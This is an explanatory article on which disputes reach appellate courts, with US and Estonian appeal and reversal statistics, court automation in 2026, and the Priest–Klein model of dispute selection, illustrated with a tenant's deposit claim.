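# Appeal rates and the selection of disputes that reach human appellate courts

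## Why does it matter which disputes reach an appellate court?

An appellate court reviews decisions that another court, tribunal or agency has made. Lawyers call the stage where a dispute is first decided the first instance. A party appeals by asking a higher court to change the result. In most legal systems, the reasons appellate judges give also become law, or something close to it, for everyone with a similar dispute. But judges can give reasons only in the cases that reach them, and most disputes end long before that point. The law therefore depends partly on which disputes reach an appellate court.

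### The path of an ordinary dispute

Suppose a tenant leaves her flat clean when she moves out, but the landlord keeps 300 euros of her deposit because the lease sets a fixed cleaning fee. The country's tenancy statute lets landlords deduct "actual losses", and no higher court has decided whether a fixed fee is an actual loss. This is a novel dispute, meaning that its outcome depends on a question of law that existing rules and precedents do not settle.

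A tenant's dispute with her landlord over 300 euros can end at almost any stage. She may not know that a statute covers it, or she may think the sum too small to fight over, and in either case no one else hears of the matter. If she complains, the landlord may pay her 200 euros to settle, but the disputed clause stays in the lease that the next tenant signs. If she files a claim and the landlord never answers, she will usually win by default, and the judge will have no need to interpret the statute.

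A judge gives the case a full hearing only if both sides persist. Even then, the judge may find that the flat was dirty and that the cleaning cost 300 euros, and so decide the claim without ruling on the fixed-fee clause. If the judge does rule on the clause, the ruling normally binds only the tenant and the landlord. The loser must then decide whether 300 euros justifies the cost and delay of an appeal. A further appeal to a supreme court may be possible, but very few deposit claims get that far.

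### What an appeal is for

Appeals correct errors and make law. If the judge misread a receipt and awarded 30 euros where the evidence supported 300, an appeal corrects the award, which benefits the parties. If the appellate court holds that a fixed fee is not an "actual loss", every landlord whose lease charges such a fee has reason to remove the clause. Such a ruling is a precedent, a decision that later courts must follow or at least treat as authority. Courts in the common-law tradition of England and the United States are formally bound by the precedents of the courts above them. In much of continental Europe the duty is looser, though lower courts seldom ignore their supreme court.

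How closely an appellate court examines a decision depends on the standard of review, which is the weight it gives to the first judge's conclusions. It usually gives heavy weight to findings of fact, because the first judge saw the witnesses, but little or none to rulings on questions of law, which it decides afresh. So the finding that the flat was dirty will probably stand, but the appellate court will interpret "actual losses" for itself.

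Access to the higher court also varies. In an appeal as of right, the court must hear any party who files correctly and in time. In an appeal by permission, the party must first persuade a court that the case deserves a hearing. Supreme courts mostly work by permission, so their judges have some choice over what they hear, but only among the cases that parties bring. Estonia's chief justice, Kõve (2026), reported to parliament in *Ülevaade kohtukorralduse, õigusemõistmise ja seaduste ühetaolise kohaldamise kohta* that 4.8% of civil cases went on to the circuit courts, the country's middle tier, in 2025, and that the Supreme Court took up 10% of applications.

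Appellate courts ordinarily wait for a party to appeal rather than look for unsettled questions themselves. One reason is neutrality, since a judge who chooses a dispute to rule on has already taken an interest in it. Judges also rely on opposing parties to supply the facts and the best arguments for each reading of the law. Waiting has a constitutional basis too, because many lawyers accept law-making by unelected judges only as a by-product of deciding somebody's case, whereas parliaments may legislate on whatever they choose. There are narrow exceptions in which a court or official opens a review without an appeal by a party.

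### Machines below, humans above

Human judging is slow and expensive. One response is to have software decide disputes at first instance, with rulings that would bind the parties unless one of them appealed. Only human judges would hear appeals, and only their decisions would set precedent. This arrangement has no settled name, but "human-only appellate tier" describes it well enough.

Some commentators have already suggested limited ways for AI to decide cases first and humans to hear appeals. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the American legal commentator David Lat proposed a pilot programme in which the parties consent to an AI judge for the initial ruling and keep a right of appeal to a human one. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's country profile *Estonia* (2026) includes a similar remark that Kõve made in 2020. He would not rule out that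 AI could handle some matters from beginning to end, with people entering only in disputes or appeals, but he was referring only to standard matters that leave no room for discretion.

This design is attractive because it seems to lower the stakes of the argument among legal scholars over whether a machine should judge anyone at all. The tenant gets an answer in minutes, at little or no cost, and a person can correct it if it is wrong. Because only human judges set precedent, they keep control of how the law changes, and the software follows their decisions.

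Human appellate courts control only the disputes that reach them. If the software interprets "actual losses" to include fixed fees, every tenant with such a clause receives the same answer and loses a few hundred euros. Unless one of them appeals, no human judge considers that interpretation, and it operates as law although nobody with authority to make law has adopted it. The cheaper and quicker the first ruling is, the more tempted people may be to accept it.

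This is an inference, and the opposite effect is also possible. A free and instant ruling might draw in tenants who today do nothing, and some of them might appeal. Which effect would be larger depends on why people drop out of disputes, and there is a good deal of evidence about that from human courts and agencies.

### What courts automate in 2026

The official record shows that courts are far from automating first-instance decisions. The broadest European survey is the *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice. CEPEJ's inventory lists 176 digital tools for courts and their users, 51 of them added in 2025. It classes 33 of the new tools as decision support, meaning software that summarises documents, extracts details from applications, or calculates sentences and compensation.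 Only two of the new tools predict the outcome of litigation. The main change in 2025 was the wider use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help with legal research and drafting.

Some of these tools help with the decision itself. In Germany, the StruKI project uses AI to help process legal aid applications and prepare cost orders in mass proceedings, which involve many near-identical claims. A Bulgarian tool in CEPEJ's inventory drafts rulings from binding case law and from decisions that appellate judges have selected. Croatia's justice ministry presented its work on the automated preparation of decisions in June 2026, according to UIHJ's *46th plenary meeting of the CEPEJ* (2026), a notice from the international union of judicial officers. An earlier notice, UIHJ's *45th CEPEJ plenary meeting* (2025), records a special mention for a Spanish project on the "hyper-automation"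 of payment orders, the fast procedure for uncontested debts.

Automation has also reached the appellate level, but only for routing cases. France's Court of Cassation has used software to sort incoming appeal briefs since 2020. Before that, a court officer had to know about 200 subject codes to route each case correctly. One data scientist built the software in two months using 15 years of human routing decisions, and slides published by the Council of Europe report a success rate above 90%.

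Some of this is traditional automation rather than AI. CEPEJ's *Which part of judicial activity must remain irreducibly human?* (2026), a summary of a June 2026 round table, distinguishes traditional automation, which applies rules that people wrote in advance, from AI, which produces probabilistic estimates and needs closer monitoring. The difference matters for appeals because a party can in principle point to the written rule that a program applied and argue that it misstates the law, whereas a probabilistic estimate gives them no such rule to challenge.

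As far as the official record shows, no European court issues binding judgments in contested cases without a human decision-maker. By June 2026, CEPEJ had received no reports of fully automated decision-making without human supervision. Its inventory relies largely on what national correspondents submit and covers mainly Europe, so it cannot establish whether courts in China or the United States issue such judgments. Private arbitration follows its own rules, and the American Arbitration Association already offers an "AI Arbitrator". CEPEJ also notes that countries have no systematic way of measuring what their tools do, and that there is no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. These data therefore cannot show whether people challenge machine-assisted decisions more or less often than others.

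In England and Wales, under the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022*, an adult accused of a minor offence that does not carry imprisonment may receive an electronic notice offering an "automatic online conviction". Anyone who accepts pleads guilty and is automatically convicted, with a fine fixed in advance by regulations. The Ministry of Justice's impact assessment, *Online convictions/statutory fixed fine*, describes an instant conviction with no magistrate involved. It counts around 890,000 cases a year in the wider class of minor offences from which the eligible cases would come.

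In such a case, the accused concedes and the statute imposes the conviction and penalty automatically, without a human or machine weighing anything. The ways to challenge the result are limited. Schedule 2 to the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* removes the usual appeal to the Crown Court, except against a sentence that magistrates have substituted for the automatic penalty. Magistrates may set the conviction aside if it appears unjust, either on request or on their own initiative. A single magistrate may not refuse a request alone; a fuller bench must consider it and let the parties speak.

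*The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought the scheme's legal basis into force in November 2023. But the option is available only for offences listed in further regulations, and in June 2024 those regulations, *The Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024), were still a draft.

### The Estonian "robot judge"

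The common claim that Estonia has built, or is building, a robot judge comes from a *Wired* magazine article of 25 March 2019. Within days it had spread to other sites, including that of the World Economic Forum, where *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) reported that the justice ministry had officially asked the government's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims. In *Wired*'s account, a party could appeal the machine's decision to a human judge, so the story became the standard example of a human-only appellate tier.

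The Estonian Ministry of Justice denies that it was developing an AI judge. In a statement of 16 February 2022, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, it called the article making that claim misleading and wrote that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition. The correction spread less widely than the story. *AI, Judges and Judgement*, a paper by Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor of England and Wales, draws on material from 2023 but still describes the ministry as exploring robot judges for claims under 7,000 euros, citing *Wired*.

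Estonia has a payment-order procedure for money claims of up to 8,000 euros. Creditors apply through the state's electronic filing system, and one department of one court, in Pärnu, handles every application. Software prepares the order from the information supplied, and the order is enforceable like a judgment. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice calls the procedure semi-automated because people still deal with questions such as jurisdiction and whether the papers properly reached the debtor. It also notes that the parties are not expressly told in the official description how the initial decision is made. In its 2022 statement, the ministry said it planned to automate the procedure further and that about half of all civil cases went through it.

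The volume has since fallen, for a reason directly relevant to the doubt about automated rulings. Many of the claims came from lenders collecting consumer debts. Estonian law requires courts to check that these lenders followed the principles of responsible lending, but the payment-order procedure does not allow anyone to examine evidence. Judges concluded that the procedure was incompatible with this duty, and the courts stopped processing these claims, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. "We're just creating more debtors," the head of the civil division at Harju District Court told the broadcaster.

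In Estonia, payment-order matters fell by 34.3% in 2025, to 31,120, while ordinary civil cases rose by 6.5%, to 37,538 (Supreme Court of Estonia, *Yearbook of Estonian Courts 2025*, 2026). The Court attributes a considerable part of that rise to consumer-credit cases leaving the fast-track payment-order procedure.

While those claims stayed in the procedure, courts could issue orders without anyone checking whether the loan was lawful. ERR reports that judges put a stop to this, which they could do because a court staffed by people still ran the procedure. Kõve names consumer credit as a continuing focus of the Supreme Court's civil chamber in 2025, so some borrowers' cases were still reaching the higher courts by the ordinary route. The ministry is looking to software to provide the missing check. *Towards fully digital courts with AI* (Lauri, 2026), a presentation by one of the ministry's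 advisers, lists AI screening of consumer-credit claims for responsible lending before the papers reach a judge.

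## How often are decisions appealed, and how often are they reversed?

An appeal rate, such as the 4.8% for Estonian civil cases, depends on which cases form the denominator as much as on the number of appeals. The same number of appeals gives a higher rate as a share of the cases that judges try than as a share of all the cases that people file. This effect is easiest to see in the United States, where courts publish unusually detailed counts.

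### The choice of denominator

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which keeps the federal judiciary's statistics, counted 22,812 civil appeals from the federal trial courts, called district courts, in the year to September 2025. In the same year people filed 303,563 new civil cases in those courts, according to the annual highlights from U.S. Courts. A further count, U.S. Courts' *Table C-4. U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated*, covers the cases that ended that year and how far each had got. These are the possible denominators, with the appeal rate that follows from each:

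| Civil appeals divided by | Number of cases | Appeals per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 303,563 | 7.5 |
| Cases ended | 407,379 | 5.6 |
| Cases ended after some action by the court | 346,705 | 6.6 |
| Cases that reached trial | 1,681 | 1,357 |

The last row shows more than 13 appeals for every trial, so it can't be read as a rate. The figure is this high because most appeals now come from cases that a judge ended without a trial, for instance by dismissing the claim. U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10 U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* shows that 4.3% of federal civil cases reached trial in 1990 and only 0.4% did in 2025.

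The most useful denominator would be contested judgments, meaning rulings that a losing party could appeal. The first three rows of the table all include settled cases, which leave nobody with a reason to appeal. But the Administrative Office stopped collecting data on contested judgments some years before Krafka, Cecil and Lombard looked for them for *Stalking the Increase in the Rate of Federal Civil Appeals* (1995). They cite older estimates that 20% of contested civil judgments were appealed in 1951 and 24% in 1970, much higher than any rate in the table except the one in the last row.

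Even with a fixed denominator, a change in the mix of cases can look like a change in litigants' behaviour. Krafka and colleagues calculated that in 1989 parties filed 15.8 appeals for every 100 civil cases that ended after court action. The equivalent figure for 2025 is 6.6, but more than half of the fall comes from one category of personal-injury suits. That category made up 162,125 of the cases that ended in 2025, most likely because thousands of near-identical claims over the same products ended together. It can account for about 550 appeals at most, and without it the 2025 rate is close to 12.

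A better method is to track individual cases and see which ones are appealed. Theodore Eisenberg, a law professor at Cornell, did this for federal civil cases that ended between 1988 and 2000 in *Appeal Rates and Outcomes in Tried and Nontried Cases* (2004). Parties appealed about 40% of tried cases and 10% of untried ones. When he counted only cases with a clear winner, the rate for untried cases rose to about 19%, while the rate for tried cases barely changed. Much of the original gap therefore came from untried cases that had no clear loser to appeal. The rest probably reflects the kind of dispute that goes to trial, in which the stakes are high and neither side would settle.

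### Federal appeals and their outcomes

Civil appeals from district courts are only part of the work of the federal courts of appeals. The twelve regional courts, known as circuits, received 41,824 appeals and related applications of all kinds in the year to September 2025. The table below shows the number of each type filed and the reversal rate among those the judges decided, both from U.S. Courts.

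| Type of appeal | Filed | Reversed (% of those decided) |
|---|---|---|
| Civil cases between private parties | 11,766 | 11.5 |
| Criminal cases | 9,392 | 7.5 |
| Prisoners' petitions, United States not a party | 6,055 | 4.7 |
| Decisions of government agencies | 5,611 | 6.2 |
| Original proceedings and miscellaneous applications | 3,544 | not calculated |
| Civil cases involving the United States | 2,616 | 11.4 |
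| Prisoners' petitions, United States a party | 2,375 | 3.9 |
| Bankruptcy | 465 | 4.3 |
| All | 41,824 | 7.9 |

People without a lawyer filed half of these, 20,878. In a U.S. Courts series that starts in 1990, the total peaked at 68,473 and had fallen to 39,788 by 2024. It is now rising again. The circuit figures in U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* add up to 44,203 for the year to June 2026.

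The 7.9% reversal rate covers only appeals decided on the merits, meaning those in which judges ruled on whether the decision below was right. The circuits closed 40,411 appeals in the year to September 2025, including 14,442 on procedural grounds, for example because the party missed a deadline or gave up. After merging related appeals, the judges decided 24,318 on the merits. The rate excludes the original proceedings among these, which are not appeals in the ordinary sense.

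When a court reverses part of a judgment and upholds the rest, the official statisticians count the whole appeal as affirmed, so the 7.9% rate understates how often appeals change a judgment.

Second, the figures for prisoners include requests for a certificate of appealability, the permission that many prisoners need before a court will hear their appeal. Almost half of the decisions on petitions where the United States was not a party were rulings on such requests. Leaving them out raises the reversal rate from 4.7% to 8.8%, above the rate for criminal appeals.

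Third, a single court can distort a national average. The District of Columbia Circuit reversed 87% of the criminal appeals it decided and accounts for 153 of the 521 criminal reversals nationwide. The most likely cause is the presidential pardons of January 2025 for the attack on the Capitol, after which the court set aside convictions still under appeal. Without that circuit, the national reversal rate for criminal appeals drops to 5.4%.

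Reversals are rarer still as a share of all civil cases. The circuit courts reversed about 1,010 district court civil judgments that year, including those on prisoners' petitions, while the district courts closed 407,379 civil cases. That is about one reversal for every 400 cases closed. The two counts cover different cases because appeals take months, but the order of magnitude is reliable.

### More lawsuits, or more readiness to appeal?

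In 1990 a committee set up by Congress warned of a "crisis of volume" in the federal courts of appeals, which it blamed mainly on a growing inclination to appeal. The number of civil appeals did nearly triple between 1977 and 1993, while the number of civil cases that district courts closed nearly doubled.

Krafka and colleagues at the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, tested the committee's explanation in two steps. They drew a random sample of nearly 125,000 civil cases that ended between 1977 and 1987 and traced each from filing until it left the federal system, with or without an appeal. They then compared total caseloads at the trial and appellate levels, year by year, up to 1993.

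They concluded that the committee was mostly wrong. They found that appeals had increased mainly because litigation had, and they found no general rise in the likelihood of appeal. Throughout the period, parties in contract, property, injury and most statutory cases filed about 8.6 appeals for every 100 cases closed.

The exceptions were prisoners' cases and, to a lesser extent, other civil rights cases. Out of every 100 prisoner civil rights cases that ended after action by a judge, prisoners appealed 8 in 1977 and almost 21 in 1987. For other prisoner petitions, mostly challenges to a conviction or sentence, the rate rose from 14 to 27. These three types of case were also becoming more numerous, so they produced most of the growth that the committee had attributed to litigants in general.

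Some types of case produced few appeals relative to their number. In 1985, Social Security claims and suits to recover overpaid benefits or unpaid student loans made up nearly 32% of the cases that district courts closed, but only 5% of the appeals. In the recovery suits, the debtor rarely contested the claim and often lost by default. A court system can therefore take on a huge number of new cases with few of them reaching its appellate judges.

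The prisoner cases also bear on whether cheaper appeals would bring appellate judges more novel disputes. Most prisoners could ask the court to waive its fees, so an appeal cost them little money. Krafka and colleagues suspected that many of the resulting appeals were filed too late or raised questions that precedent had already settled. They knew of no study of prisoner appeals confirming this and inferred it partly from the high appeal rate. Many courts still acted as if it were true, with staff lawyers screening the appeals and special panels of judges deciding many of them without a hearing. If the suspicion is right, removing the cost of an appeal raises the number of appeals much more than the number of new legal questions.

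### Civil trials in state courts

State courts hear far more disputes than federal courts, including almost all disputes between landlords and tenants, but their figures are less complete and much older. The best-known figure comes from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Approximately 15 Percent of State Civil Trials Are Appealed*, which reported on a study of civil trials that ended in 2001 in 46 large counties. The researchers followed the cases until April 2005 and found 1,204 appeals.

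Parties appealed about 15% of the trials overall. They appealed 11% of tort trials (which concern injuries and other wrongs), 21% of contract trials and 24% of property trials. Appeals were more likely when more money was involved. Parties appealed about a third of trials over defective products, compared with 5% of trials over car accidents, where awards tend to be small. They also appealed disputes over rental and lease agreements less often, according to *Civil Trials on Appeal* (Waters 2007), a separate analysis of the same trials.

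These rates apply only to disputes that reached trial. A tenant who settles before trial or never sues is counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

Of the appeals, 43% never led to a ruling because the parties withdrew them or the courts dismissed them. Some parties settled during the appeal, and Waters notes that litigants sometimes appeal mainly as a bargaining move. Delay also discouraged appeals, since the middle-tier state appeal courts took 503 days to clear three-quarters of their cases. Judges reversed or modified the result in a third of the appeals they decided. Overall, appeals changed the result of roughly three trials in every hundred. States' highest courts granted further review in only 25 cases.

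The state reversal rate of a third is not directly comparable to the federal rate of 7.9%, because the state rate covers only tried cases and the federal rate covers every kind of decision. Waters, who finds a 30% rate for the intermediate appellate courts, also counts any partial reversal or modification as a reversal, whereas the federal statisticians count a partial reversal as an affirmance. These figures therefore don't show whether state trial judges make more mistakes than federal ones.

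The survey had one more round, on trials that ended in 2005. Heise and Wells (2016), in *Revisiting Eisenberg and Plaintiff Success*, report that it covered 8,872 trials in 141 counties, including small ones, and that parties had appealed 1,290 of those trials by the end of 2009. That is 14.5%, close to the roughly 15% found in the earlier, narrower sample.

Those trials are now more than twenty years old, and the survey appears to have had no successor. Heise and Wells still relied on it in 2016 and knew of no larger collection of state civil appeals. Newer figures exist for individual courts, but they leave out the trials that nobody appealed.

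### Why defendants do better on appeal

In the 46 counties, defendants who appealed succeeded about twice as often as plaintiffs who did. *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?* (2009), by Eisenberg and Michael Heise, analysed 8,038 trials and 549 concluded appeals from the first round of the survey. Appellate courts reversed in 41.5% of the appeals that defendants brought and 21.5% of those that plaintiffs brought. They reversed in 33.7% of appeals from jury trials and 27.5% of those from trials by a judge alone.

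In 2001, Eisenberg and Kevin Clermont had reported a similar advantage for defendants in federal appeals, which they attributed to the attitudes of appellate judges. As Waters summarises the argument, these judges generally defer to the trial court, but they defer more to a trial judge, as a fellow expert, than to a jury. If they also suspect that juries sympathise with injured plaintiffs, they will look hardest at verdicts for plaintiffs. Eisenberg and Heise concluded that such attitudes help to explain the state figures too.

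But unbiased appellate judges could produce the same numbers. A later paper by Eisenberg and Henry Farber, *Why Do Plaintiffs Lose Appeals?* (2013), lists three other possible explanations in its subtitle: biased trial courts, litigious losers and low trial win rates. If trial courts favour plaintiffs, an unbiased appellate court will reverse more verdicts for plaintiffs because more of them are wrong. If losing plaintiffs appeal on weaker grounds than losing defendants do, their appeals will fail more often. And if most plaintiffs in some field have weak cases, most of their losses will be correct, while a larger share of their few wins will be mistakes.

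Heise and Wells offer some evidence on the last of these explanations. They merged the two rounds of the survey, for a total of 16,910 trials and 1,992 appeals in which the loser challenged the winner's judgment. If plaintiffs' low win rates explained the defendants' advantage, plaintiffs should find it harder to keep their victories in the fields where they seldom win. They found no statistically significant link between plaintiffs' success at trial and their success in defending the verdict on appeal. That counts against the explanation, though a link too weak to detect in some 2,000 appeals could still exist.

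The way researchers count reversals may also contribute to the gap. The Bureau of Justice Statistics groups modifications with reversals, so a defendant who persuades an appellate court to reduce an award of damages is counted with those who get the judgment reversed. A plaintiff who lost outright has no award to adjust and needs the court to overturn the judgment. This way of counting would favour defendants even if both sides' arguments were equally good, but it is unclear how much of the gap it explains.

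The difference of six percentage points between jury and bench trials may partly reflect differences between injury cases and contract cases, rather than the effect of juries. Parties do not choose between a judge and a jury at random, and Waters reports that judges heard 72% of the contract trials in 2001.

The cause matters less for the development of the law than the effect on who appeals. A lawyer who knows these rates will advise a losing plaintiff more cautiously than a losing defendant. Appellate courts would then hear relatively more of the legal questions that defendants want answered.

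### How few appeals make law

Even an appeal that reaches a final decision usually sets no binding precedent. The federal circuits issue published opinions, which bind later panels of the same court and the district courts below it, and unpublished ones, which generally do not. An unpublished decision may still give reasons, and lawyers can read and cite it.

The circuit courts decided 24,318 appeals on the merits in the year to September 2025, and U.S. Courts classed 85.9% of them as unpublished, which leaves about 3,430 published decisions. The district courts received 382,692 new civil and criminal cases in the same year. That is fewer than one published decision for every hundred new cases, even counting the many published decisions in appeals from agencies rather than district courts.

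The circuits differ widely in the share of merits decisions they publish. The First Circuit, in New England, published 38%, while the Ninth, which covers the West Coast and has by far the largest caseload, published less than 8%. The difference is partly due to the mix of cases, since the Ninth receives more than half of all appeals against federal agencies, and probably partly due to habit. The same legal question therefore has quite different chances of producing a precedent in Boston and in San Francisco.

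Publication is only a rough sign that a case was novel. Judges sometimes publish opinions that usefully restate settled law, and in unpublished decisions they can pass over questions that deserved a proper answer. The 14% publication rate could therefore overstate or understate the share of merits decisions that resolve novel disputes, but it gives a fair idea of how many the judges intended as precedent.

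The Supreme Court reviews few circuit decisions, so the circuits' rulings are final on most questions of federal law. Of the 2,600 petitions from the circuits that reached an outcome in the year, the justices granted 113, according to U.S. Courts. The Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026).

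### Why a low reversal rate is weak evidence of accuracy

A reversal rate is not a safe estimate of how often lower courts err, because it depends on which cases are reviewed. If appellate judges reverse only 8% of the decisions they review, it doesn't follow that the decisions nobody appealed are at least as sound. The Texas Supreme Court reversed in 72.3% of the argued cases it decided in its 2024–2025 term, according to The Texas Lawbook. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)* gives 74.6% for the US Supreme Court's October 2024 term. These figures don't mean that three-quarters of all lower-court decisions are wrong, since both courts choose their own cases and mostly take ones in which something already looks doubtful.

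Courts that must hear every appeal also see a selected group of cases, because the parties decide which rulings to appeal. Suppose a court makes 1,000 rulings on tenants' deposits, the losers appeal 50 of them, and the appellate court reverses four. The reversal rate is 8%, but the number of errors among the other 950 rulings depends on which losers appeal. If the 50 were a random sample, about 76 of the others would also be wrong. If losers can tell when a judge has made a mistake, and appeal mainly then, the others might contain hardly any errors. But if the tenants with the best grounds cannot afford to appeal, or never realise that the judge misread the statute, there could be several hundred.

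The figures above suggest that appealed cases are far from a random sample of trials, since parties appealed a third of product liability trials but 5% of those over car accidents. Trial courts' mistakes are unlikely to follow the same pattern. Later sections cover the theory of how disputes are selected for appeal, including the Priest–Klein model.

An affirmance also doesn't always mean that the appellate judges agree with the first judge. They defer to the first judge on the facts, so they uphold some findings they would not have made themselves. And the appeals that end without a ruling may include some of the strongest. For example, a landlord who expects to lose a tenant's appeal has good reason to pay the tenant to settle before the judges rule on the lease.

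These problems would presumably carry over to automated rulings, though no court has yet produced the data to confirm it. If software wrongly allowed fixed cleaning fees, and the few tenants who appealed argued only about whether the flat was clean, appellate judges would uphold nearly all of the rulings, and the low reversal rate would hide the legal error.

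## Why are the disputes that get litigated not a random sample?

A trial usually costs both sides more than a settlement, so judges mostly decide disputes in which something stopped the parties from settling. The best-known theory of what stops them comes from George Priest and Benjamin Klein. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), they argued that the disputes most likely to reach trial are the close ones, in which the facts lie near the line between winning and losing. If so, tried disputes differ systematically from settled ones, a difference known as a selection effect.

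Many people remember the article for a bolder prediction, that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of all trials regardless of the law. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews four decades of theory and evidence on both claims. The first claim has held up much better than the prediction about win rates.

### The Priest–Klein model

In a simpler version of the deposit dispute, the tenant gets her 300 euros back if she left the flat reasonably clean. Priest and Klein represent each dispute as a point, y, on a line, which here measures how clean the flat was. The decision standard, y*, is the least cleanliness the law accepts. The tenant wins if y is at or above y*, and otherwise the landlord wins. The true outcome is never a matter of chance in this model, so anyone who knew y exactly would put the tenant's chance of winning at either 0 or 100%.

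Both sides know y*, but neither knows y exactly. The tenant, as plaintiff, estimates y as yp = y + εp, and the landlord, as defendant, estimates it as yd = y + εd. The errors εp and εd are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so about two-thirds of errors fall within σ of zero.

Each side allows for its own error and works out the chance that the tenant will win:

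Pp = Φ((yp − y*)/σ) and Pd = Φ((yd − y*)/σ)

Pp and Pd are the tenant's and the landlord's estimates of the chance that the tenant will win. Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into the share of a bell curve that lies below it. If the tenant's estimate falls exactly on the standard, the distance is zero and she gives herself a 50% chance.

The remaining symbols are sums of money. J is the amount the landlord must pay if he loses. Cp and Cd are what a trial would cost the tenant and the landlord, and Sp and Sd are what it would cost them to settle. C and S are the totals for both sides. The tenant will accept any offer of at least PpJ − Cp + Sp, which is what she expects to win at trial, less the cost of the trial, plus the cost of settling. The landlord will pay at most PdJ + Cd − Sd. If her minimum is higher than his maximum, no settlement suits both of them and they go to trial.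 Rearranged, the condition for a trial is:

Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

Lawyers and economists call this the Landes–Posner–Gould condition, after the three scholars who developed it in the early 1970s. The left side is how far the parties disagree about the tenant's chances, and the right side is what they would save by settling, as a share of the amount in dispute. A trial can happen even if neither party is biased, because the tenant will sometimes overestimate her chances while the landlord underestimates them, just by chance.

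### Which disputes go to trial

Priest and Klein added to the older condition by showing that the parties disagree most about disputes near the standard. Klerman and Lee illustrate this with two disputes in which the parties' estimates of y differ by one standard deviation. In the first, the plaintiff's estimate is exactly on the standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation below it. In the second, the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the standard and the defendant's is three below.

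To apply the trial condition, suppose a trial would cost the tenant and the landlord 60 euros each and a settlement 10 euros each. Settling would then save them a total of 100 euros, a third of the deposit. Priest and Klein used the same threshold of one third in their simulations, according to *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016).

| | Tenant's estimate on the standard | Tenant's estimate two standard deviations below |
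|---|---|---|
| Tenant's estimate of her chance (Pp) | 50% | 2.2% |
| Landlord's estimate of her chance (Pd) | 16% | 0.1% |
| Disagreement (Pp − Pd) | 34 points | 2.1 points |
| Threshold ((C − S)/J) | 33.3 points | 33.3 points |
| Least the tenant will accept | 100 euros | −43 euros |
| Most the landlord will pay | 98 euros | 50 euros |
| Result | Trial | Settlement |

The parties misjudge the flat by the same amount in both disputes, but the error affects their view of who will win much more in the first dispute than in the second. Most of the area under a bell curve is near the middle, so a shift of one standard deviation there changes the tenant's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, while the same shift far from the middle changes it by about 2.

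The first dispute only just goes to trial, because the parties are 2 euros apart. Even a dispute close to the standard goes to trial only if the tenant is more optimistic than the other party by a wide enough margin. At this threshold, the formula gives a dispute exactly on the standard a 22% chance of trial, compared with about 4% for one two standard deviations away.

Whether a dispute goes to trial depends as much on the threshold as on the distance. If a trial cost the two sides together only 6 euros more than a settlement, the threshold would be 2 points and both disputes in the table would go to trial. The disputes tried in a cheap court should therefore be closer to a random sample than those tried in an expensive one.

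The second dispute also shows a weakness in the model. The tenant would expect to spend 60 euros on a trial to win about 7, so her threat to go to court is not credible, and a real landlord would probably pay her nothing. Lee and Klerman note that Priest and Klein assume the threat is credible. The model leaves out people who give up, although many small disputes end that way.

A close dispute also may not raise a new legal question. If the tenant left the flat on the borderline between clean and dirty, the judge decides a question of fact, and the answer will matter to nobody else. In a dispute over the fixed cleaning fee, the facts may be clear while the law is not. The model allows for this because, as Lee and Klerman point out, the errors may come from misreading the law as well as the facts. But uncertainty about the law does not lead to a trial unless the parties also disagree about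 the tenant's chance of winning. If both lawyers put her chance on the fixed-fee question at 50%, Pp and Pd are equal and the parties should settle, leaving the question open. If her lawyer puts it at 80% and the landlord's lawyer puts it at 30%, they should go to trial. This is an inference from the model, which gives no estimate of how many trials raise new legal questions.

### From close cases to a 50% win rate

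As the parties' estimates become more accurate, σ shrinks and trials occur only in a narrow band around the standard, y*. Within a narrow enough band, about as many disputes lie above the standard as below it, so plaintiffs should win about half of the few trials that remain. This holds even if most tenants leave their flats spotless, because those disputes lie far from the standard and settle.

Priest and Klein supported their claims with simulations and graphs instead of proofs, so scholars disagreed for three decades about what the article claimed. Lee and Klerman separated it into hypotheses and tested most of them mathematically. The table lists the five relevant here. Its last column covers rival models, in which one side knows more than the other.

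| Hypothesis | Claim | True in the Priest–Klein model? | True when one side knows more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Yes | Yes |
| Fifty-percent limit | As the parties' errors shrink towards zero, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% | Yes, if the stakes are equal | No general tendency towards 50% |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | Sometimes | No general tendency towards 50% |
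| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials | Yes, as errors shrink | Apparently nobody has checked |
| No inferences | The win rate at trial reveals nothing about the law or the judges | No | No |

The 2016 proofs of the trial selection, fifty-percent limit and asymmetric stakes hypotheses need only mild conditions. Roughly, disputes must occur at every point on the line, and their number must not jump along it. A further hypothesis, that the win rate in the limit does not depend on how disputes are spread along the line, also held.

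The fifty-percent bias hypothesis is less reliable. It implies that if tenants would win 80% of deposit disputes when every dispute went to trial, their win rate in actual trials will be closer to 50%. Lee and Klerman proved this for parties who predict trial outcomes very accurately. For less accurate parties, they could prove it only by assuming more about how disputes are distributed, for instance that they follow a bell curve. Under other distributions, the hypothesis can fail.

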